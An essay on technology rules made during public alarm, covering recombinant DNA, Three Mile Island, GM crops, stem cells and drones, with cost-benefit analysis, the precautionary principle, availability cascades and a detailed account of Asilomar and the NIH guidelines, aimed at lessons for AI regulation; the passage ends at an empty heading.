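# Technology Rules Made in Fear: What Worked, What Misfired and What Follows for AI

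## The five episodes and how to judge a rule made in fear

Fear-driven regulation means rules whose timing or strictness owes much to public alarm about a technology, whether or not the alarm was justified. The alarm usually comes in a salience spike, a short period when a risk gets far more public and political attention than before. Since the 1970s, governments have written such rules for technologies including recombinant DNA, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, embryonic stem cells and civilian drones.

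Lawmakers now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on the advice of more than 100 experts, calls it an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Enough time has passed since the five older episodes began to see what their rules did.

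### The five episodes

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from one organism to another's. In this episode, the scientists themselves raised the alarm. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to bacterial DNA, and colleagues worried that engineered microbes might escape and spread disease. In 1974, *A Controversy On Tape* recounts, Berg and other leading molecular biologists used *Science* and *Nature* to announce a voluntary pause. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause in 1975 with a plan for containing the experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned that plan into conditions on its grants in 1976.

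People also feared an accident with nuclear power, but this time the public was more afraid than the engineers. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the same month that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-catastrophe at a nuclear plant, came out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing agency, had tightened its requirements throughout the 1970s. After the accident it tightened them again, often for plants that already had a licence or were half built, a practice called backfitting.

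In the late 1990s, European shoppers and environmental groups feared that genetically modified (GM) crops would harm the people who ate them or the wildlife around the fields. They had just lived through "mad cow" disease, when British ministers had told them that beef was safe. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. Its laws of 2001 and 2003 then required a safety assessment for each product, followed by a vote by national governments.

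Embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue of the body, and in the 1990s scientists could get them only by destroying a human embryo. Many religious conservatives in the United States thought this was wrong in itself. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. Fear of human cloning added to the opposition after Scottish researchers announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. In 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for work on stem cell lines that already existed.

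Pilots feared collisions with drones, civil liberties groups feared spying, and security officials feared attacks. In 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declared that nobody could fly a drone for business without its specific approval. Congress created a way to get exemptions in 2012, as public worry was growing.

| Technology | Height of the alarm | Main rule | Next large change |
|---|---|---|---|
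| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1974–1977 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | NIH loosens them from 1978 |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1979 | NRC requirements after Three Mile Island, from 1979 | NRC limits backfitting, 1985–1988 |
| GM crops (EU) | 1996–1999 | Halt to approvals, 1998; new laws, 2001 and 2003 | Approvals resume, 2004 |
| Embryonic stem cells (US) | 1997–2001 | Funding limits, 1996 and 2001 | President Obama lifts the 2001 limit, 2009 |
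| Civilian drones (US) | 2012–2015 | No business flights without approval, 2007; exemptions, 2012 | General rule for small drones, 2016 |

Whether evidence can ease a fear depends on the kind of fear. A biologist who worries that a microbe will survive outside the laboratory may stop worrying after enough tests show that it dies there. No test will reassure someone who objects to destroying embryos. Fear of attack raises a different problem, because an attacker may ignore the rule.

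### Three verdicts

A rule is miscalibrated if it is much stricter or much looser than the evidence supports. It is captured if a regulated group, or that group's rivals, shaped it to serve their own interests over the public's. It is effective if it prevents enough harm to justify the burdens it imposes.

More than one of these can apply to the same rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), remarks that European farmers invoke precaution to hold off American competitors, who rely more on GM crops. If he is right, that helps show who gained from the European rules, but not whether the crops were dangerous. A rule can also be effective for three years and miscalibrated for the next twenty because nobody got round to removing it.

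Whether a rule counts as miscalibrated depends on the date at which we judge it. Officials can use only the evidence they have, and it seems unfair to blame them for missing a fact that somebody discovered ten years later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar view held by the philosopher Christian Munthe, that a responsible decision is one its makers can still defend on the information they had, even if it turns out badly. Hindsight is still useful for deciding whether to keep a rule and for identifying false alarms and missed hazards. A "false alarm" is a regulated hazard that proved absent or negligible, and a "missed hazard" is a real one that governments left alone or regulated too late, with asbestos as the standard example.

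The two judgements are hard to separate in the case of Three Mile Island. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports that the presidential commission on the accident expected the released radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. The commission published its findings within the year, so anyone who wanted stricter rules because they thought the accident had poisoned people across Pennsylvania was wrong on the evidence available in 1979. But the accident also showed that a reactor could fail in ways its operators had not understood, and that was a respectable reason to tighten some rules.

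### Is the rule worth its cost?

The basic comparison is short. A rule is worth having if

probability of harm × size of harm × share prevented > cost of the rule.

Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, in any unit, and a rule would prevent half of that loss. The rule's expected benefit is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 50. If the rule costs 10 a year, it breaks even after 5 years. It passes if the government lifts it after 3 years, at a total cost of 30, but fails badly if the government keeps it for 30 years, at a total cost of 300.

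This assumes that the 1% is the chance that the technology is dangerous at all, and that any danger becomes apparent within the first three years. If the 1% chance recurred every year, the benefit would be 50 every year and the rule would be worth keeping permanently. Much of the disagreement over old rules is about which of these situations holds.

The absence of harm shows neither that a rule was a mistake nor that it worked. In this example, the technology was harmless all along in 99 cases out of 100, so no disaster comes and the rule looks like a false alarm. It was still a good rule if the government lifted it in time. If "half" means that the rule prevents every second disaster outright, then no disaster comes in 199 cases out of 200, and the rule is the reason in exactly one of those 199.

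The probability is the hard part, because nobody has a good estimate of it at the start of a scare. One way around this is to calculate how likely the harm would have to be to justify the rule. In the example, that threshold is 0.6% for the three-year rule and 6% for the thirty-year rule. People who cannot agree on a probability can sometimes agree that it is below 6%.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, did this for another policy made in fear. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, annual US domestic counterterrorism spending rose by about $75 billion. They assumed, generously, that the increase cut the risk by half. It would then pay for itself only if the country would have suffered, without any security measures, 300 attacks a year on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, at about $500 million each, or three on the scale of September 11 every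 four years. They counted 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the United States in twelve years, most small, and concluded that the increase had probably been too large.

An obvious worry is that the count comes from a country with the measures in place. Mueller and Stewart considered whether the authorities had foiled large plots and kept them secret, and found little reason to believe it. They did not condemn all the government's spending after the attacks, and hardened cockpit doors appear to have been worth the money.

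Compliance is the obvious burden of a rule, but delay is one too. Scientists raised it as early as the first Asilomar meeting, in 1973, when Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying that "it behooves us to accept some risk". A rule can also create replacement risk, the harm done by whatever people use in place of the restricted technology. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think that the coal and oil plants built instead of reactors after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident surely caused many more health problems than the accident did.

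One adjustment instead raises the amount worth paying for a rule. Sunstein notes that most people offered a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980 take the certain loss, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. People buy insurance for the same reason. A government that shares its citizens' dislike of rare disasters could reasonably pay somewhat more than 50 for the rule in the example, but it is hard to see how it could justify 300.

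### Waiting for evidence

A government can usually wait and learn more, but the comparison treats the decision as now or never. The economist Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), worked out the value of being able to wait. Firms cannot recover the money they spend on complying even if the hazard proves imaginary, which favours waiting, but some damage is permanent, which favours acting now.

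In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, an irreversible policy should wait until the damage from each unit of pollution reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. γ is always above 1 and falls as future damage becomes harder to predict. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the damage must reach twice the ordinary threshold. If the volatility doubles, the multiple rises to about 3.7.

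The multiple comes from assuming that the policy is permanent and its cost sunk, so it is a strong argument against regulating in a hurry only when those conditions hold. A rule that the government can drop next year has a much smaller sunk cost, which removes most of the case for waiting. When a reversible rule could prevent permanent damage, uncertainty becomes a reason to act early. It therefore matters a great deal whether a rule has a revision procedure, a built-in way to loosen or tighten it as evidence arrives.

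Waiting also has to produce evidence, and sometimes it does not. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of technology regulation, separates learning by waiting, which delays the gains, from learning by doing, which risks an irreversible scale-up of something dangerous. Learning by doing was hard to avoid with recombinant DNA. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could determine the reality without experimenting. A complete ban would have prevented the experiments that might have provided evidence for lifting it.

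Economists who model AI rules mostly take a position in between. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose two stages, in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses the results of any trial to decide between release and withdrawal. Both results come from models. A real regulator must also be willing to approve release after the trial, and regulators in some of the five episodes were slow to do that.

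### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992 has a weak form, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures when damage might be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, has a stronger form that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a possibly harmful activity.

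Sunstein accepts the weak form but objects to a strong version, which calls for regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argues that this version "leads in no direction at all", because precautions create risks of their own. A ban on GM crops may leave some people without cheaper and healthier food, and a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and Sunstein doubts that the move was justified on health grounds, given the anxiety, depression and suicides that can follow from uprooting people. Taken literally, the strong principle forbids both the technology and the ban on it. He argues that people do not notice this because they have only one of the risks in view.

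Defenders reply that he has picked an easy target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most real formulations refer to serious harm, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. That is fair, but it does not help when the precaution is itself seriously dangerous. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel makes the same complaint about defenders who want the principle to apply only above some minimum level of evidence, because the harms of the precaution may meet that minimum too.

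Steel's answer is the best available. He asks that a precaution be proportional to the threat, which requires it to pass two tests. The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. The second is efficiency, which means that regulators should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass the first test. In the case of nuclear power, a rule against any energy source that may plausibly do serious harm would close the reactors and then the coal plants that replaced them, so it cannot justify closing the reactors. A requirement for sturdier containment buildings is much more likely to pass the consistency test, at least until the expense drives utilities back to coal.

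This does rescue the principle from contradiction, but "better safe than sorry" can no longer decide a case by itself. The regulator has to look at the harms on both sides first, which is a good part of what Sunstein wanted. For the weak form of the principle, he suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might support more research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence actual controls. The scientists at Asilomar took a similar approach in 1975, seven years before the United Nations first wrote a precautionary principle into an international document. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

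## How public alarm turns into rules

Regulators who want to match a rule to the evidence seldom get to choose when they write it. Usually an event such as an accident or a leak comes first. News coverage makes the danger easy to recall, and people judge it partly by what their neighbours seem to think. Doubters find it awkward to speak up, so politicians hear alarm from almost everybody. They then pass a law or press an agency to write a rule.

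The best-known name for this process, "availability cascade", comes from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It describes a self-reinforcing process in which repeated public mention of a risk makes the risk seem more likely and doubt harder to voice. Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1. Houses and a school went up around it. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but did not consider them threatening.

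That summer a resident, Lois Gibbs, started going door to door with a petition. In August the state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" and asked pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. The other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents screamed at him that he was killing their children. He agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense, and President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency.

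Scientists who reviewed the evidence soon began to suggest that officials had exaggerated the danger, but the alarm kept growing. In 1980 a study for the Justice Department found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before peer review, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Reviewers later found it badly flawed. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

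Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. The EPA took 6,000 samples of soil, air and water and reported in 1982 that it had found no evidence of contamination, and follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends. These findings are decent evidence that the panic went too far, but weaker evidence that the site was harmless. Kuran and Sunstein's source for the follow-up studies is a catalogue of "unfounded health scares". Also, fewer than a thousand families moved away, and a modest rise in a rare cancer would be very hard to detect among so few people.

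### What people believe and what they hide

The cascade starts with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Kuran and Sunstein argue that two social pressures then amplify it.

The informational part is that people learn from what others seem to believe. A resident who has never tested the water hears that three neighbours are worried and concludes that they cannot all be wrong. This is sensible, since hardly anyone has time to test the water. But the neighbours may have reasoned the same way, so a whole town can share a belief based on very little evidence.

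People also protect their reputations by hiding doubts that might make them look stupid or callous. A resident who privately thinks the danger is exaggerated nods along, and the next person takes that nod as evidence and becomes sincerely more worried. Officials have an extra reason to hide their doubts, since one who thinks a spill is harmless may still sound concerned in case it turns out to be dangerous.

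Evidence for the reputational part is harder to find, because hidden doubts leave few traces. Kuran and Sunstein report that people who questioned the danger at Love Canal were accused of helping a cover-up, so the pressure was probably real. They have no measure of how many residents or officials privately disagreed, but they suggest getting one by comparing anonymous polls with what people say in public.

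Some people set off cascades on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs". Their main example is Gibbs, who decided with her neighbours to take a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to stay in the news. The term is not meant as an insult, and many of these people believe what they say. Companies also set off cascades, for instance by publicising the most outrageous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits.

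The 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, was more calculated. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that the story would keep spreading without its help. The group estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. By the time the EPA settled on a figure of one in 250,000, the manufacturer had stopped selling Alar in the United States. Reporters had little reason to wait for a better number, because a newspaper or television station that stops to check a frightening story risks a rival running it first.

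### Dread and probability neglect

Not every danger can start a cascade of public alarm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause so much public concern. Surveys provide part of the answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that people in the United States and elsewhere consistently see nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks but worry much less about medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as more risky.

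Slovic argues that dread and unfamiliarity drive perceived risk. People dread a hazard that they did not choose, cannot control and believe could kill many at once. A hazard is unfamiliar if it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. When survey respondents rated thirty technologies and activities on nine such qualities, nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every undesirable one. Trust and benefit also matter. Patients, for example, know what an X-ray is for and usually trust the doctor who orders it.

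Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to the odds, which psychologists call probability neglect. Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked 67 Harvard Law School students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. They randomly split the students into four groups, varying the size of the risk and whether the question described the cancer in gruesome detail. The average answers were as follows.

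| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |

When the description was plain, students would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, but when it was gruesome, they would pay hardly any more. Zeckhauser and Sunstein concede that some students may have learned from the gruesome description that this was an especially bad way to die. But that should also have raised the amount they would pay to remove the larger risk, which barely increased.

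The groups had only 13 to 20 students each, so the exact figures are unreliable. An earlier experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found the same pattern. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10.

If frightened voters would pay almost as much to remove a tiny risk as a larger one, a politician gains very little by telling them the risk is tiny. This makes public pressure less likely to produce well-proportioned rules.

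### When governments act

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy change needs three things at once: a problem that people notice, a proposal that somebody has already worked out, and politicians willing to act. Public alarm alone is therefore not enough to produce a law. Kingdon called the short period when all three coincide a policy window. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, describes how a "focusing event", which is sudden, rare and harmful, can open one. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics.

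Love Canal fits this account well. The EPA was already drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before newspapers made the place famous in 1978, and the publicity got the law through Congress. A law passed during a panic can therefore have been drafted before the panic began. The proposals that already exist when public alarm makes legislation possible may matter as much as how frightened people are.

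The opportunity to make new rules also passes. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, few people notice a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and great enthusiasm for solving it, realises what a solution would cost, gradually loses interest and moves on. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea by tracking changes in the organisation of the US federal government as a sign of policy activity. This activity came in cycles and peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

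If that cycle is typical, governments create most of their regulatory institutions when the public is most attentive and has had the least time to think about the cost. By the time better evidence arrives a few years later, hardly anyone is watching. Public concern about toxic waste did not fade this way, however. In 1987, well after the Love Canal scare, the EPA found that Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites as the country's worst environmental problem. Kuran and Sunstein think a cascade can leave behind a belief that survives contrary evidence, because each doubter would be penalized socially for speaking up and could change little alone. In either case, a government that wants to loosen a rule has little public support, because people either have lost interest or are still afraid.

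None of this shows that rules passed soon after disasters are worse than other rules. A fair test would compare them with rules on similar risks from quieter years, and Kuran and Sunstein do not attempt one. They chose their cases because they "nicely illustrate the phenomenon", so we cannot use them to estimate how common bad rules are. The closest they come to a test is comparing the cost per life saved, which was about $100,000 for American safety rules on steering columns and space heaters and well over $10 million for some rules on carcinogens. They attribute part of the gap to cascades. But they do not separate rules that followed a scare from rules that did not, and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has disputed the underlying figures.

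### The case for public alarm

Agencies and firms can ignore a serious hazard for years, and sometimes only a public outcry makes them act. According to Birkland, outrage over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. Kuran and Sunstein agree that cascades can do a lot of good. Silence can spread in the same way as alarm. In the 1970s, for example, people who disliked cigarette smoke mostly kept quiet because asking a smoker to move risked an angry reply. Availability entrepreneurs often break this kind of silence.

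A second defence comes from a guide to risk controversies by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It argues that laypeople and experts are often solving different problems, so the public is not simply getting the numbers wrong. An expert may count expected deaths, while other people also care whether the victims consented, whether one accident could kill thousands and whether the damage would fall on future generations. It is hard to see why a democracy should ignore these concerns. Kuran and Sunstein accept much of this. They do not think the government must regulate bicycles before coal-fired power plants, even if regulating bicycles would save more lives. They ask only that people make such choices with an accurate idea of the facts.

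This defence explains well why people might fear nuclear waste more than an equal risk from radon, but it has more trouble explaining probability neglect. In another experiment that Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, people reacted the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000,000, although the size of the risk did matter to them when it came from radon. Someone who cares about consent should still prefer the smaller of two risks that nobody consented to. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention a possible reply, which is that people may have been objecting mainly to a company imposing any risk on them at all, and that objection does not shrink much with the odds. If so, they were not confused, but a safety rule that only reduces the risk will not satisfy them.

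### Slowing a cascade

Kuran and Sunstein want to give officials more protection from sudden demands without taking the final decision away from voters. Outside scientists would review the evidence behind a proposed rule, and agencies would have to compare its costs and benefits. A new committee in Congress would rank risks and have some say over spending. A public website would set out what scientists know about each risk and where they disagree. Courts would strike down rules whose costs were grossly out of proportion to their benefits. Kuran and Sunstein also see some merit in laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about a product, though they admit that such laws might discourage honest warnings.

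"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation," a 1999 paper by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, would give the largest role in correcting public misjudgments of risk to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules. The office, which Sunstein was later appointed to run, would look for serious risks the public was neglecting as well as small ones it had exaggerated.

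Their own main case, Love Canal, suggests that information will not be enough. In 1980 Governor Carey set up an expert panel, which endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects but had no appreciable influence on what happened next. A review can probably stop a cascade only if it comes early or if somebody has the power to delay a decision because of it. The drawback is that this power would also delay decisions when the public is right.

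### Where the model fits badly

Of the five episodes, the European fear of GM crops looks most like a cascade, and Kuran and Sunstein use it as an example. By 1998 European shoppers strongly opposed GM food, while Americans were fairly relaxed about it, perhaps because most of them did not know how common it was. The science was the same in both places. Copying one's neighbours does not fully explain the European fear, because after "mad cow" disease Europeans also had good reason to trust official reassurance less.

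In Kuran and Sunstein's account, a cascade happens when some people's fear causes other people's, not when millions of people react independently to the same event. Three Mile Island frightened a great many people at once, and surely some of them frightened others. But the accident cannot explain why the NRC had already been tightening its rules for years before it happened.

Recombinant DNA reverses the model because the alarm began with the scientists who knew the most about the experiments. The public may have taken its fears from them.

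The availability heuristic explains little of the dispute over embryonic stem cells, which was not mainly about probability. The FAA's 2007 drone rule came years before public worry peaked, so a cascade among the public cannot explain it.

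## Laboratory safety levels that could be lowered: recombinant DNA

The alarm over recombinant DNA began with a plan by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, to put genes from the monkey tumour virus SV40 into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described it at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene would spread among people and contacted Berg to insist that the work stop. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz gave up the experiment anyway, and that winter Berg suspended this line of work.

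Recombinant DNA soon became much easier to make. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a simple way to join pieces of DNA that a particular enzyme had cut. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to build hybrid plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA, and showed that the hybrids multiplied inside *E. coli*. With another of Berg's students, they then did the same with frog DNA. Boyer had described the first results at a conference in June 1973, and worried scientists there wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

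The committee's July 1974 letter proposed the voluntary pause for two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them genes from animal viruses. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference.

### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

About 150 people, a third of them scientists from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and proposed precautions for each.

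Moving genes between bacteria that already swap them in nature usually posed a minimal risk and required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. DNA from frogs or insects usually posed a low risk. DNA from mammals and birds posed a moderate risk because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Scientists were to put off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

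The organisers admitted that their estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They therefore wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as evidence arrived, and they suggested annual workshops to reassess it. They also asked for research on basic unanswered questions, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors. NIH later wrote stricter rules, but without a clear procedure for changing them.

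### Four kinds of laboratory and three grades of bacteria

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar ended. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organise the conference, wrote in 1976 that the committee's guidelines took a year and a half of intensive work. Most critics of the July 1975 draft thought it too lax. In December the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, held a public meeting on the result in February 1976, announced the final guidelines in June and published them in July.

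The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment meant keeping microbes inside the laboratory, and it came in four levels.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory, with work on open benches |
| P2 | Restricted entry during experiments, and safety cabinets for work likely to throw droplets into the air |
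| P3 | Controlled entry, air that flows inwards, and cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | A separate building or sealed area, airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, showers, and treatment of waste and exhaust air |

Biological containment meant using microbes that would probably die if they escaped the laboratory. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by the NIH official Bernard Talbot, describes three levels. EK1 used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with certain approved plasmids or viruses to carry the new DNA. For EK2 and EK3, scientists weakened the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or altering it so that sunlight and bile would kill it. They also had to send the committee data on how well the bacteria survived.

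NIH set a P level and an EK level for each class of experiment, based on where the DNA came from, how thoroughly the scientist had purified it, and whether the host could survive outside the lab or pass the DNA on. It treated DNA as more dangerous the more closely its source was related to humans. It banned the classes of experiment that looked most dangerous. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants.

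The two kinds of protection could partly replace each other. The Asilomar organisers had expected that more effectively weakened bacteria would allow simpler laboratories, which gave biologists a reason to develop such bacteria.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) called this system considerably more stringent than Asilomar's, even though nobody knew of any hazardous organism created by the technique. It also suggested that escaped bacteria would seldom last long, because foreign genes would usually be a burden to them. A strain that grew 10% more slowly than its natural rival would fall from 90% of a population to one in a million within about 200 generations, or a little over a week. That argument did not cover genes that help bacteria survive, such as those for antibiotic resistance. NIH acknowledged that its confidence in the guidelines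 rested essentially on scientists' judgement.

### Cambridge and Congress

While NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The university advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, but the notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory. In June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the article reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called hearings, where he asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any city.

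The city council stopped the research and appointed a citizens' board to study it. Talbot describes a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work, but *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes a three-month halt to all recombinant DNA work. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February, banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

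Politicians who distrusted Harvard appointed a group of laypeople at the height of a local scare, yet the group reached conclusions fairly close to the experts'. It probably helped that the council waited for the group's report before writing a permanent rule. The governor's expert panel at Love Canal had no such influence.

But Cambridge scientists were unhappy. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and another Asilomar organiser, complained that the city forbade research that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Until Harvard finished its P3 laboratory, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or further away.

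Companies later found an advantage in Cambridge's rules. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, its managers knew the city was stricter than other places but thought the political battle there was over. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and faced 200 suspicious residents and talk of a ban. Scheffler argues from such cases that stable local regulation helped the Boston industry grow. The size of that effect is hard to know, since both firms also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT.

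Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, many of them because NIH could not bind private companies through its grant conditions. More than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees. The sponsors disagreed on several provisions, and none of the bills reached the floor of either house. The guidelines still did not bind companies, though from January 1980 NIH ran a formal scheme for voluntary compliance. Because the bills failed, NIH could loosen its guidelines without asking Congress to amend a law.

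### The evidence that changed the rules

In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what scientists knew about K-12. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Since most experiments used K-12, this conclusion removed much of the case for strict containment.

Evidence that the risk was lower than feared also came from outside safety research. Biologists found that the genes of higher organisms contain introns, stretches of DNA that a cell has to edit out before it can make the right protein. Bacteria seemed to lack the machinery for this, so an animal gene that ended up in one by accident would probably not work.

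Viruses were a separate worry because the inserted DNA might itself be infectious. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, pressed NIH to reconsider its rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, by the historians Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), describes how EMBO's delegate told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that Europeans were already doing experiments still barred in the United States. For example, French regulators had approved P3 containment for work on a virus that American rules allowed only at P4. The next month, American and European virologists met at Ascot, England, and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in *E. coli* was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky.

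EMBO also organised a direct test with polyoma, a virus that infects mice. In 1976 it proposed joining the virus's DNA to a plasmid, putting the hybrid into *E. coli* and seeing whether it made mice ill. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports tests that measured how well the hybrid DNA infected mouse cells grown in the laboratory. None of the hybrids was as infective as ordinary polyoma DNA, and most were significantly less so.

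This was good evidence against the fear that recombination would make a virus more dangerous, although it covered only one virus. EMBO was not neutral, because it worried that strict rules would leave European biologists behind and planned the tests partly to get the rules relaxed. The experiment's design therefore deserves close scrutiny, but a mouse virus in mouse cells was a fairly severe test.

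The work took about two years and required approval from a British government committee and help from the microbiological defence laboratory at Porton Down. Fredrickson complained in his memoir that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", and the polyoma tests support his complaint. EMBO's committee was discussing the final results in February 1980, more than a year after NIH had made its first big revision. The results helped to justify further loosening, but the first round depended mainly on the agreement about K-12 and the virologists' judgement at Ascot.

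### The 1978 revision

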